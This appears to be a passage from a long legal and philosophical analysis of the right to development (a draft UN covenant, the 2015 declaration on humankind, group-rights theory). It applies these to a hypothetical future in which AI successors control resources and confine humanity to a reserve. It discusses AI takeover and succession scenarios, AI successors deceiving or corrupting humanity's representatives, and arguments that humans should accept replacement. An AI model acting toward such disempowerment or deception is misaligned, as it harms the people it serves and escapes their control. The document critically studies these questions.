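Articles 8 and 10 to 12 use a scheme common in human rights law, in which states must respect, protect and fulfil a right. Suppose a people depends on a river. To respect their right, a state must not poison the river. To protect the right, the state must stop a factory from poisoning the river. To fulfil the right, the state may have to build a treatment plant.

Under Article 10, the duty to respect covers a state's dealings with other states as well as its own conduct. A party must not impair another state's ability to meet its obligations under the right, or knowingly help or coerce that state to breach them. It also must not get round the covenant by acting through an international organisation. For example, a rich country could not use its influence at an international lender to make a poorer one close its clinics if the covenant barred it from forcing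 the closures directly.

The commentary on the draft extends a state's duty to respect beyond its borders when its activities have "direct and reasonably foreseeable" effects there, though Article 10 itself does not contain those words. Mussi notes that several human rights bodies take a similar approach but that the European Court of Human Rights rejected it in June 2025. European governments could therefore accept Article 10 but dispute how far it reaches.

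Article 14 also makes it a violation of the right to development to coerce a state, economically or politically, into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights, where the coercion breaches international law. This would support China's and Egypt's objections to unilateral sanctions. But the article protects a state's freedom of action, so a government sanctioned for abusing its citizens could invoke it too. Its effect would depend largely on which sanctions international law already forbids, since the article lists none.

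Article 11 requires a state to take reasonable measures to stop people, companies, groups, other states or "agents" that it is in a position to regulate from impairing the right to development. The duty applies if the conduct happens at least partly on the state's territory, if the person or company has its nationality, or if the state has a legal duty to supervise the business. A government might therefore have to act against one of its country's mining companies for displacing villagers on another continent.

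The draft covenant does not define "agents", but Article 2 defines a "legal person" as any entity with its own legal personality that is not a human being, a people or a state. Article 3(k) gives everyone a duty to respect the right, and under Article 7 all persons, peoples, groups and states must not take part in violating it. An attempt to bring AI systems under the covenant would probably start from these broad terms. The terms' practical effect on companies would still depend on governments, because a company cannot join the treaty.

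International organisations can join the draft covenant, but Article 9 gives them a lighter duty than states. They must not knowingly help or coerce a state or another organisation to breach its obligations. Mussi thinks this is too narrow, since they have no specific duty to respect, protect or fulfil the right to development themselves. This omission could matter a great deal to an indebted country whose economic policy depends on the terms of an international loan.

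Article 12 requires each state to enhance the right progressively through its own measures and through international assistance and cooperation. Its more concrete part concerns equal opportunity within countries and, like Article 8 of the declaration, does not cover inequality between them. This part adds water, sanitation, social security and, where applicable, digital inclusion to the declaration's list of basic services.

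### The duty to cooperate

Article 13 is the draft's main answer to the dispute between rich and poor states. It requires states to cooperate to solve international problems, end poverty, raise living standards and promote human rights. Individually and jointly, they must take "deliberate, concrete and targeted steps", including removing obstacles to the right to development and reviewing their existing international agreements.

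Article 13(4) lists 13 ways to create a fairer international order. It calls for an open and equitable trading system with special treatment for developing countries. On finance, it covers debt relief, tax evasion, the regulation of global markets and a stronger voice for developing countries in economic institutions. It also includes climate finance, access to science, and safe and orderly migration.

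The draft covenant is far more detailed than the declaration, so a poor country could at least identify the subject on which it thought a rich one had failed to cooperate. But its verbs are mostly weak, such as "promoting", "encouraging" and "enhancing". Article 13(4)(d) calls for more representation in international institutions without fixing a share of votes, so a rise from 2 percent to 2.1 percent might be enough to comply.

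Article 13(4)(i) covers the transfer of environmentally sound technology "on favourable terms", but only "as mutually agreed". If a company wants $10 million for a patent and a government can pay $1 million, neither has to accept the other's price. Rich states would have to promote such agreements, but they would not have to ensure that any particular one succeeds.

Mussi considers these provisions a significant advance because they give states specific areas in which to act. But she thinks several of them resemble policy guidelines, and that terms such as "equitable" and "open" provide few objective criteria for judging compliance. She considers it too optimistic to expect the article to restructure the world economy, since the draft does not explicitly make correcting the global imbalance of power an aim of cooperation.

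### Does anyone have to pay?

According to Mussi, the draft, like the declaration, contains no explicit obligation to transfer or redistribute resources. The closest provision is Article 13(2)(e), which requires parties to take steps "to mobilize" financial, technological and other resources so that states, particularly poorer ones, can meet their obligations under the covenant.

Suppose a country needs $500 million a year for clinics it has promised to build. It could argue that its richer partners must help find the money, since they accepted a duty to mobilize resources for this purpose. Those partners could reply that a bank loan or private investment would count, that dozens of states share the duty, and that the article sets no amount. The country would have a good case against a partner that did nothing, but a much weaker one against a partner that did very little.

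Outside the draft covenant, the UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid. The main donors in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, together gave about a third of 1 percent in 2024, less than half of that. Article 13(4)(f) would require states to encourage aid, including by carrying out "any existing commitments", but it would not make the target compulsory.

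By the OECD's count, only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the aid target in 2024. Denmark and Sweden voted against that year's General Assembly resolution on the right to development, and Luxembourg and Norway abstained, according to the UN's voting record. Governments can therefore be generous and still refuse to acknowledge a legal claim. Doudou Thiam had drawn this distinction between a gift and a legal claim in the 1960s. People living on a reserve under AI successors would have the same reason to care about it, because a donor can reduce a gift whenever its priorities change.

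Because the target is a percentage, aid that met it would grow with the donor's income, as a fixed share would. However, it would give recipients no part of the donor's existing wealth and no say in how the donor used that wealth.

In July 2025, the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development published a study of international cooperation. Mussi finds that it clarifies the duty to cooperate only indirectly, by describing the features and principles that should shape cooperation. It sets no minimum levels of aid or binding financial commitments and does not clearly divide responsibility among states, so each country that could help a poorer one can still say that others should go first.

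Article 15 recognises that poorer states may need special measures because of "historical injustices", conflicts, climate change or other disadvantages, including economic and technical ones. These measures may include preferential terms of trade and special funds.

Under Article 15, a country may qualify for help because another state exploited it or because it has poor infrastructure, which avoids the argument over restitution that divided the delegates at Algiers. Since disadvantage alone could be a reason for help, the article would suit a human claim against AI successors that had done nothing wrong. But it says only that poorer states "may require" such help, through instruments that states have mutually agreed on, so each richer state could refuse the terms on offer.

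### Future generations

Article 24 of the draft says states must ensure that their decisions and actions do not leave present or future people less able to realize their right to development. This is more demanding than the Rio Declaration's wording about the *needs* of future generations, which Article 3(g) of the draft repeats.

If human governments accepted a permanent reserve that could feed and house everyone for a thousand years but left no room for new industries or institutions, they might meet their descendants' needs and still violate Article 24. The governments would be responsible for the breach whatever the AI successors had done, because the duty applies to states when they make decisions. They could answer that a worse settlement, or none, would have compromised their descendants' development even more. The article contains no test for choosing between bad options.

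Mussi notes that Article 24 would be the first provision to codify sustainable development in a human rights treaty. She is surprised that the draft adds so little about the environment, given how much the pursuit of development has damaged it. The draft imposes no concrete obligation on states to remedy environmental harm.

### Supervision without complaints

Under Article 26, states that joined the covenant would meet every year to review how they were carrying it out. Their reports would be voluntary. Article 28 would create a body of independent experts to help them in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive manner".

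Under the draft covenant, individuals and peoples could ask a new expert body to comment on situations in which states had harmed their right to development by failing to cooperate. Existing human rights treaties do not offer this, and their supervising committees normally consider what a state has done to the person complaining. The new body could examine wider failures, such as several governments blocking a country's debt relief.

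The experts would not act as a court, and Mussi stresses that the procedure is not a conventional complaints procedure either. The experts would not decide whether a complaint was admissible or whether a state had violated the covenant. She also doubts that people could usually tell how a lack of cooperation had affected them. A farmer might know that a clinic had closed, but not whether the cause was a trade rule, a foreign creditor or his own government's budget.

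The provision refers to "States", not "States Parties". According to Mussi, the drafters chose this wording so that the experts could also comment on countries that had stayed out of the treaty. The experts could therefore comment on a rich state even if the covenant's obligations did not bind it.

Disputes between states could go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agreed. A state could leave the covenant with a year's notice. A people that used the new procedure would receive only a comment, whereas the Ogiek have orders that Kenya is legally bound to obey, even if it has ignored most of them.

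More governments might join and report honestly if they did not fear punishment. That could help states that want to improve but do not know how. It would do much less against a powerful party that understood its duty but did not want to carry it out.

### How the treaty question affected the votes

The General Assembly has voted on the right repeatedly since 2007, with very different results.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
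|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly session of 2007–08 | 136 | 54 | 0 |
| December 2008 | 182 | 4 | 2 |
| December 2024 | 132 | 25 | 30 |
| December 2025 | 127 | 23 | 32 |

In 2008, only the Marshall Islands, Palau, Ukraine and the United States voted against the resolution, while Canada and Israel abstained. But 54 countries had opposed a resolution on the same subject in the previous session, so the later figures do not simply reflect a long decline in support.

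The treaty question probably explains part of the change. Mussi cites the earlier resolution as an example of the campaign for a new convention, and the 2008 resolution as an example of the more modest aim of some legally binding instrument. Governments that disliked a convention could accept the second text without committing to a particular treaty. But the resolutions also dealt with other subjects, so the treaty wording may not have decided every vote.

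The 2024 resolution on the right to development noted the Council's decision to send the draft covenant to the Assembly for negotiation. According to the UN's voting record, 16 EU members voted against it and the other 11 abstained, whereas in 2008 no EU member had opposed the resolution or abstained. The other nine votes against came from Argentina, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States.

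Fewer states opposed the right to development than opposed some related resolutions. In the Third Committee, which votes before the full Assembly, the resolution on the right to development received 129 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions. On the same day, 55 states voted against the resolution on a democratic and equitable international order. Many of the governments that did not support the right to development abstained rather than vote against it. Some of them might join a negotiation, if only to weaken the articles they disliked.

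### The anniversary meeting of September 2026

World leaders met in New York on 23 September 2026 to mark the declaration's fortieth anniversary, about ten weeks early. *Forty Years of the ‘Right to Development’* (Bafana, 2026) reports that they warned the most vulnerable people had missed out on the declaration's promises. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the anniversary "a call to action". According to allAfrica, he pointed to longer lives and a dramatic fall in extreme poverty, but also to rising debt, conflict and widening inequality.

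Guterres included artificial intelligence among the new tests for development. He thought it had enormous potential to improve lives but could also exclude and divide people. Sun asked for joint efforts on the challenges AI raises. Both were talking about the technology's effects on people and countries, not about duties that AI systems might have.

Burundi's representative, speaking for the African Group, wanted governments to put the right to development into practice in a meaningful way. The group argued that countries, particularly those with a history of exploitation, should be able to choose their own path of development "without external interference". It also joined other developing countries in expecting more help from the rest of the world. Wanting both help and independence is not contradictory, but it makes the duty of outsiders harder to define, because aid given without conditions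 may be spent on a government's palace, while attaching many conditions is a form of interference.

India called for the early adoption of the covenant, according to The Tribune's *India affirms commitment to inclusive development, international cooperation, multilateral reform*. Madbouly more cautiously welcomed the work on a binding framework but wanted a dialogue that built consensus and preserved the substance of the right. Building consensus could conflict with preserving the substance, since the easiest way to win over the 16 EU members that voted against in 2024 might be to remove the duties that developing countries most want.

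UN officials and diplomats met again at UN headquarters on 30 October and called for concrete action, according to China Daily's *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development* (2026). Mussi had written in June that the covenant might advance quickly or go through long negotiations.

The covenant would need only 20 ratifications, so its supporters could bring it into force without any rich country. Those 20 states would then have to cooperate with one another and would have new duties towards their own people. But the countries with the most money, technology and votes in international institutions would have no obligations under the treaty unless they joined.

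## The 2015 declaration on humankind: can humanity as a whole hold such a right?

The 1986 declaration and the draft covenant both give the right to development to persons and peoples. In 2015 a French group proposed giving it to humanity itself, in a text usually called the Universal Declaration of Humankind Rights in English. A human claim against AI successors would need the same right-holder. But the text is not legally binding, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether something as large and divided as humanity can hold a right.

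### A text written for a climate conference

François Hollande, then president of France, wanted a declaration ready for the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. That June he gave the task to Corinne Lepage, a lawyer and former environment minister. Her group of lawyers, campaigners and former officials delivered a draft on 25 September. Lepage (2015) explains in *Declaration universelle des droits de l’humanite* that the group chose a declaration over a treaty because states could adopt it much more easily, although its legal force would be modest.

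The French text, which the Association des Amis de la Déclaration des droits de l'Humanité reproduces in *Déclaration Universelle des Droits de l'Humanité* (2025), has a preamble, four principles, six rights and six duties. The preamble defines humanity as all human individuals and organisations, across past, present and future generations.

The drafters hoped that the Paris conference or the UN General Assembly would adopt the declaration, but neither did. Le Bris, a member of the drafting group, writes in *The legal implications of the Draft Universal Declaration* that Hollande sent it to the UN Secretary-General on 28 April 2016. Verfassungsblog's *The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Humankind* reported that the aim was for the Assembly to adopt it that year.

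The declaration's signatories include the city of Strasbourg and the Marseille Bar Association. Nos Colonnes, a Masonic website, also lists the Grand Orient of Switzerland and an African grand lodge, whose signatures became public at the text's tenth anniversary in May 2025. None of these bodies can commit a country. The Association des amis de la Déclaration Universelle des Droits de l'Humanité, which campaigns for the declaration, says the text would not bind even the states that adopted it.

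### Existence, development and destiny

Article 3 of the declaration sets out the principle that humanity should continue to exist. It calls for people to act prudently, respect nature, and make every effort to prevent serious or irreversible consequences across generations. A well-run reserve for humans could satisfy this principle, since it would keep humanity alive indefinitely.

The principle may also require less than it seems to. Lepage writes that her group and the French foreign ministry agreed that the principle did not call into question the strategic interests of France, which has nuclear weapons. The group also moved a proposed right against weapons of mass destruction to a list of alternatives because it thought states would not accept such a right.

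Article 4 would be more useful against a fixed reserve. In the translation Le Bris appends to her article, it forbids present generations to cause "an excessive reduction of resources and choices for future generations". People on a reserve might have plenty to eat and still have far fewer choices than their ancestors. But Article 4 does not define "excessive". It also restricts only the present generation of humans, so it limits what people may agree to but not what AI successors may offer or impose.

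Article 6 gives humanity a right to "responsible, equitable, inclusive and sustainable development". This wording is less specific than the 1986 declaration's, because it mentions neither constant improvement nor participation. The drafters' commentary offers two definitions. The first defines sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. The second, from the UN Development Programme, describes human development as enlarging people's choices. Choices can keep expanding after everyone's needs are met, so an open-ended claim would have to rely on the second definition, even though the commentary is not part of the declaration.

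The drafters also considered a fifth principle, against any reduction in environmental protection. In explaining it, Lepage remarks that progress in protecting human rights means improving them, not freezing them. That is a good short statement of the objection to a fixed reserve, but it appears in the commentary on a principle that the drafters left out.

Article 10 gives humanity the right to choose its own destiny freely. People must exercise this right with the long term in mind and with regard to the natural rhythms of humanity and nature. The commentary contrasts human time with the time of "techno-science" and financial markets. If human parliaments needed ten years to debate a question that AI successors could settle in an afternoon, Article 10 would be a reason to make the successors wait. But Article 10 does not mention resources, so the successors could reply that people were free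 to choose any destiny possible within the reserve.

The preamble places responsibility for meeting the duties to humanity above all on states, but also on peoples, companies, other organisations and individuals. It does not list AI systems. Article 14 could still matter before any successors existed, because it requires present generations to direct scientific and technical progress towards the preservation and health of humans and other species. That duty would apply to the people and companies building advanced AI.

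### Is humanity a people?

If humanity counted as a people, it would not need the 2015 text, since peoples already hold the right to development. In paragraph 151 of the Endorois decision, the African Commission listed features that members of a people tend to share: a historical tradition, racial or ethnic identity, culture, language, religion or ideology, a connection to a territory, and a common economic life. Humanity has no common language, religion or ethnic identity, but it does have a territory, the Earth, and world trade gives it something like a common economic life.

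A group does not need every feature on the list, which ends with an open category of other bonds, including collective suffering from the loss of the rights that the African Charter gives to peoples. A Kenyan herder and a Japanese accountant have little in common today that sets them apart from anyone else. If AI successors confined both to the same reserve, the two would share a loss and be distinct from the AI successors. But on this argument, humanity would become a people only after losing what the right is supposed to protect.

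In its 2017 Ogiek judgment, the African Court took "peoples" to cover a state's population, as a constitutive element of the state, and ethnic groups within that population, provided they do not challenge the state's sovereignty or territorial integrity without its consent. Humanity is neither a state's population nor a group within one. The Court did not reject humanity's claim, since it was deciding a dispute about one forest under a regional treaty and had no reason to consider a group larger than a state. But the wording of Article 22 of the African Charter also counts against the claim. It gives *peoples* equal enjoyment of the common heritage of *mankind*, which suggests that its drafters distinguished the two.

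In its 2024 study A/HRC/57/40, the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development rejects any single definition of "peoples". This leaves room for an unusual case but does not recognise one. Anyone claiming the right for humanity would still have to explain why "peoples" should cover all of humanity when lawyers have used it for parts of humanity.

Alternatively, every people could claim the right at once. Nearly everyone belongs to the population of some state, so about 200 claims would cover almost all living humans, and nobody would need to prove that humanity is a people. However, AI successors could then settle with each people separately. If Iceland and then Chile accepted generous terms, the remaining countries would have fewer allies after each deal. None of them could object on humanity's behalf, because each would hold a right only to its own development.

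### What it takes for a group to hold a right

Even if no legal definition fits humanity, there may be a moral case for treating it as a right-holder. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), sets three conditions for a collective right. First, people's interests must justify putting somebody under a duty. Second, those interests must be in a public good, which is roughly something that nobody can supply to one member of a group and withhold from the others, and people must have them as members of that group. Third, no single member's interest is enough to justify the duty by itself. One Scot's interest in Scottish self-government, for instance, could not justify reorganising the United Kingdom, but the interests of several million Scots might.

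Humanity's claim to direct its own development meets most of these conditions. One person's wish for humanity to settle other planets would hardly oblige AI successors to give up a planet, but the same wish in billions of people might. A self-governing humanity is also a public good, since nobody could provide it for one person and not for her neighbour. It is less clear that people have this interest *as members* of humanity. Belonging to a nation shapes a person's language, habits and loyalties, whereas few people think of being human as a membership, though they might start to if non-humans ran the world.

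Raz's account adds interests together, so a claim is weaker when fewer individuals share the interest behind it. This could work against humanity. People in a reserve whose managers held the population at ten million would have a weaker claim to grow than people in a reserve of ten billion. If AI systems had interests of their own and outnumbered people, their combined interest in the same resources might also outweigh humanity's.

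Peter Jones, in *Human Rights, Group Rights, and Peoples' Rights* (1999), distinguishes two ways a group can hold a right. Its members may hold the right jointly, in which case it rests on their interests and has no holder apart from them. Or the group may hold it as an entity with its own moral standing. Jones thinks jointly held rights can be compatible with human rights, but he does not think the rights a group holds as an entity can be human rights.

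Joint holding would suit humanity in one respect, because people would need only a shared interest, not a common language or tradition. Most of the African Commission's list would therefore become irrelevant. But people who have not been born cannot yet join in holding a right. The 2015 declaration instead treats humanity as an entity, which could keep the same right for a thousand years while all its members changed.

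Le Bris notes a similar ambiguity in the term "collective right". It can mean a right that people exercise together but enjoy individually, such as the right to strike. Sengupta described the right to development in nearly the same way. It can also mean a right held by the group itself. Le Bris uses this second sense for humanity, which she calls an "autonomous entity". Yet she also denies that humanity is more important than its members, whom she considers its essence. If all its value comes from them, it is hard to see what the entity adds, apart from continuity between generations.

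Jack Donnelly objects to calling any group's right a human right. He defines a human right as one that a person has simply by being human. Only individuals are human beings, so only individuals can have human rights. Donnelly accepts that groups have other kinds of rights, such as a trade union's right to own its headquarters.

Humanity is not a human being, so the objection applies to it too. But humanity is an unusual group because everyone belongs to it just by being human. Unlike a right of the Ogiek, which excludes most people, a right of humanity excludes nobody. If all humans held the right jointly, each holder would be an individual who meets Donnelly's requirement of being human. He could still answer that a right is not an individual's if no individual can claim it alone.

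Le Bris largely agrees with Donnelly on this point. She separates the rights of humanity from human rights, and criticises the theory of "third-generation" human rights, or solidarity rights, for making it unclear who holds them. This separation avoids Donnelly's objection, but hardly any courts or committees apply rights of humanity, whereas many apply human rights.

She also sees a practical advantage in a collective holder, because someone claiming for humanity would not have to prove that a particular person had suffered harm or was about to. In 2005 a petition on behalf of Inuit peoples asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to hold the United States responsible for the effects of climate change. The Commission dismissed it because it could not determine from the petition whether the alleged facts amounted to a violation. The residents of a comfortable reserve would also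 need to be able to bring a claim without proving harm to a particular person.

### Humanity's right against individual people

A human government could also enforce humanity's right against its own citizens. Lepage mentions the "integrity of the human species" among the rights that might develop from the declaration. Suppose a woman on the reserve wanted a brain implant so that she could follow the successors' proposals. The government might forbid it in the name of the species, even though the implant would expand her choices. If birth rates fell, officials might cite the continuity of humanity to press people to have children.

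The drafting group recognised part of this danger. It considered giving humanity legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and bring claims in its own name. The commentary warns that future generations, or some parts of the present one, could then assert rights against a majority or a section of the people now alive. The group listed the idea among the alternatives it left out, but the reason it gave for leaving them all out was that states would probably refuse them.

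Article 11 describes human rights and the rights of humanity as inseparable but gives no rule for conflicts between them. Le Bris would first look for the cause of a conflict and try to remove it. If that failed, she would weigh the two rights using tests of necessity and proportionality, and neither kind of right would always prevail. She would also consider whether the individual's right is one that a state may never suspend, such as freedom from torture. Under this approach, the government would have to show that the implant seriously threatened humanity and that a milder rule would not be enough. It would struggle to show this about one woman's implant, but might have a better case if nearly everyone wanted one.

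Generations can also come into conflict. Because Le Bris regards humanity as indivisible, she concludes that later generations cannot turn against earlier ones. On her view, people born on a reserve could not bring a claim against the ancestors who had accepted it. AI successors might go further and argue that humanity, as a single right-holder across generations, had already consented. The descendants could reply that Article 4 forbids any generation from excessively limiting the choices of later generations, so consent to such a limit should not count.

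### The common heritage of mankind

Humanity already holds one kind of right under international law. Article 137 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) vests all rights to the mineral resources of the deep seabed beyond national waters in "mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's members, acts on humanity's behalf.

Under the convention, the area the Authority holds in reserve also grows as mining expands. A company that wants to mine must propose an area large enough for two operations and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for its own mining arm or for developing countries. Because the company does not know which part it will get, it has a reason to divide the area fairly.

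In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the Authority could claim compensation if a company or state damaged the seabed. Each state in the convention could do the same, because states owe one another a duty to protect the seabed environment. They could therefore claim for damage to humanity's property even if no particular country had been harmed.

But the common heritage principle is a narrow model. It covers minerals in a place where nobody lives, and it gives humanity a share in a resource but no say over humanity's wider development. The Authority also has no power over states outside the convention, so a party strong enough to ignore it can try to take what belongs to humanity. The United States has never joined, and in April 2025 its government ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

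Space law would matter more to people who wanted to expand beyond a reserve. The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and the solar system's other bodies, except the Earth, the common heritage of mankind. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined it, and no space authority exists to act for humanity. Many more states have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". That treaty leaves all states free to explore, which most benefits whoever has the most rockets, and it does not vest resources in humanity.

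### Who could speak for humanity

The Seabed Authority is easier to accept as humanity's representative because governments limited it to a single subject. Some jurists want to extend the model to the environment, or even to a world government. Le Bris thinks this is legally possible but that humanity would first need some political unity. She also warns of a "global Leviathan", an all-powerful body that claims to embody everyone. A central representative would also add a risk in negotiations with AI successors, because they could get humanity's agreement by persuading, deceiving or corrupting just one institution.

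States can instead represent humanity's interests alongside their own, which the French jurist Georges Scelle called "functional duplication". For example, a government that protects a World Heritage site acts for both its own country and humanity. With many governments involved, no single one could give up all of humanity's rights. But Le Bris expects states to hesitate, or to go to court selectively, when humanity's interests conflict with their own. A government whose country received cheap energy from AI successors would have a strong reason not to bring humanity's case against them.

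She therefore wants a larger role for private organisations and citizens. Her example is a lawsuit in which the Urgenda Foundation and 886 individuals persuaded a Dutch court in 2015 to order their government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The government was appealing when she wrote, but the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The case supports her argument that citizens can protect a common interest when governments do not, but the claimants won on individual human rights and did not need a right of humanity.

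Article 16 of the 2015 declaration requires states to set up ways to ensure respect for humanity's rights, but leaves open who may claim them. The African Commission left that question to the Endorois themselves, but humanity has no customs for settling it. AI successors could use disagreements about who represents humanity as an excuse for doing nothing, as Kenya did with the Ogiek. To prevent this, people would need to agree before negotiations began on who could accept or refuse an offer, and how.

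## Proposals for humanity's share in a world run by AI successors

People would need some idea of what a good offer looked like before they could decide who may accept one on humanity's behalf. Proposals from philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers range from giving humanity nothing to giving it most of the reachable universe. They mostly argue from welfare, bargaining power or the value of the far future, and few treat humanity's share as a question of human rights.

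### One part in ten thousand

The best-known division comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). The paper considers minds that run on computers and whose interests matter morally. Some of these could be "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. They might copy themselves using few resources, think thousands of times faster than people and feel pleasures that human brains cannot produce. In one example, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of digital life for each month of human life.

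Many ordinary principles would then work against humans. If a government paid everyone the same basic income and the digital population grew quickly, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. If every mind had a vote, the digital majority would control both the payments and the law of property. A simple utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, would have humans give up everything and die out once they were no longer useful.

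Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this. They compare three ways to divide all resources:

| Humans' share | Super-beneficiaries' share | For a total utilitarian | From an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Far below the best | Best |
| 0% | 100% | Best | Disastrous |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps over 90% as good as the best |

Under the compromise, the digital minds give up 0.01 percent of what they could have had. Humans give up much more, but Shulman and Bostrom expect advanced AI to create so much wealth that this share would still make people very rich. They also see the compromise as a way to hedge against uncertainty about which moral theory is right and to reduce conflict.

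Under a fixed share, humanity's holdings would grow with the total, so their size would depend on the timing. The world now produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, and 0.01 percent of that is about $1.50 per person. The total would have to grow ten-thousandfold before the share matched what humanity has today. If the successors eventually reached all the matter they could ever use, the total would stop growing, and so would humanity's holdings.

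### What the remainder is worth

Shulman and Bostrom do not show how they reached the figure of over 90 percent. The figure depends on how quickly extra resources stop improving people's lives. Suppose, for illustration, that human well-being starts at zero today and rises by one point each time humanity's resources multiply by ten.

| Total resources compared with today's | Gain if humans get everything | Gain if humans get 0.01% | Second gain as a share of the first |
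|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 million times | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 10²⁰ times | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 10⁴⁰ times | 40 | 36 | 90% |

On this scale, the small share always leaves humans four points lower, because a ten-thousandth is smaller than the whole by four factors of ten. That loss would cancel the whole gain in the first row but only a tenth of the gain in the last. If well-being levelled off faster, the compromise would look good much sooner. But a person who wanted humanity to found as many new societies as possible would get only a ten-thousandth of what she hoped for, because each society needs its own land and energy.

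*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the paper conflates the number of digital minds with how well each one uses resources. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual that uses resources better than any human, but their first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds will probably be very numerous. The existence of a trillion ordinary minds does not make any of them a super-beneficiary, and some philosophers deny that many small claims add up to a large one. However, numbers alone could lead to the same share for humans. If 80 trillion digital minds and 8 billion humans divided everything equally, the humans would get about 0.01 percent.

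### Making the offer last

Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to preserve a good arrangement than to describe one. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well, want to uphold the arrangement, and design later minds to want the same. Some people would object to engineering a mind's wishes. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences.

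One proposal compares humanity to other minorities that societies protect at some expense, including elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison fits poorly with an open-ended claim to development, because conservationists try to keep rhinos alive without asking what they might want to become, and the royal family lives very comfortably but does not govern.

The paper refers to "rights and privileges for the human incumbents", including property rights. It defends them as a wise compromise, whether or not the best moral theory would require them. Humans would therefore have rights under the agreement, but no prior right to be offered such an agreement.

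Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives some reason to think that designers could make such an arrangement reliable. They could test an AI system in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones, and might learn to read its thoughts directly. Forethought also warns that humanity could permanently lose power if developers keep building more capable and more numerous systems without learning how to make them reliable. But a reliable arrangement would also carry a risk, because if people accepted a 0.01 percent share and their grandchildren thought it a terrible deal, AI systems built to uphold the agreement would hold the grandchildren to it.

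### Comfortable survival as a catastrophe

Some philosophers define existential catastrophe so broadly that a rich and safe humanity could have suffered one. The definition in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) covers the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If people could have settled thousands of planets but had to stay for ever on one island, they would have lost most of that potential even if every islander was happy.

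These definitions help humanity less than they seem to. Bostrom's covers intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include AI systems that people built. Ord counts any new moral agents that humans give rise to as part of humanity. If the successors led wonderful lives, they might fulfil the potential that humans had lost. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on many views, failing to create super-beneficiaries would itself be an existential catastrophe.

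*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum post, is instead about the civilization that grows out of today's humanity, which might one day have non-biological members. Alien AI systems don't count as part of it unless that civilization would endorse them after reflection.

The post predicts that AI systems will probably keep humanity alive if they care about it even slightly, because doing so would take very little of their resources. Similarly, people would probably save a civilization of intelligent octopuses from dying out if they could do so easily and safely. Humans could then live as well as a small share of resources allowed, but they could never grow to match the strongest AI systems, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation. A small share would also limit how long people and their societies could last in the very distant future, as usable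 resources ran out everywhere.

According to the post, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% would give humanity 400,000 of them. The objection is therefore to a permanent limit and to who gets the rest, and has little to do with poverty.

The post argues that it would be better to avoid a division. If AI systems allotted humanity a small share within ten years, people would have given up the chance to keep far more by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years. This claim is open-ended, but it rests on the value of the future and does not use the language of rights. It is also mainly a claim against other humans, who would have to stop building the successors. It would not help people already living under AI successors, and a long pause might deprive people alive today of medical advances.

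Commenters on the post disagreed about whether humanity would get even a small share of resources. One compared the sunlight Earth needs to a couple of dollars from a billionaire's fortune, and observed that billionaires do not give everybody a couple of dollars. Another replied that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of the successors' resources would be enough to preserve humanity.

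People could lack more than resources. *Varieties of Doom* describes life in a "terrarium" where an AI system secretly plays everyone a person meets, so a resident might own a galaxy and still never affect anybody else.

### The case for giving way

Some writers think humans should accept replacement. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, welcomed a "post-biological" age that would belong to "the children of our minds", as quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In his book *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, supported for a while by tame superintelligences.

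The comparison with children supports a better offer than Moravec's. Parents do not lose their homes when their children grow stronger than them, and some countries require adult children to support their parents. In Singapore, people aged 60 or over who cannot maintain themselves can ask a tribunal to order their children to pay. But such a duty covers only a parent's needs, so by itself it would justify only a reserve.

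Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training AI systems through rewards), argues that succession by AI is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he started from the premise that no body could give humanity a common view of how to run the world. He expects researchers to work out how intelligence functions and to go well beyond the human level. He thinks the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. Truthdig quotes him as saying that "we should not resist" succession, although the machines may "displace us from existence".

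The claim that humanity cannot coordinate is open to doubt. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* criticizes a similar argument by the AI company Mechanize for ignoring the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. A more deliberate civilization could choose which technologies to develop. But even if Sutton's forecast is correct, it is only about who will have power. Correctly predicting that a mining company will dominate a town would not entitle the company to the residents' houses.

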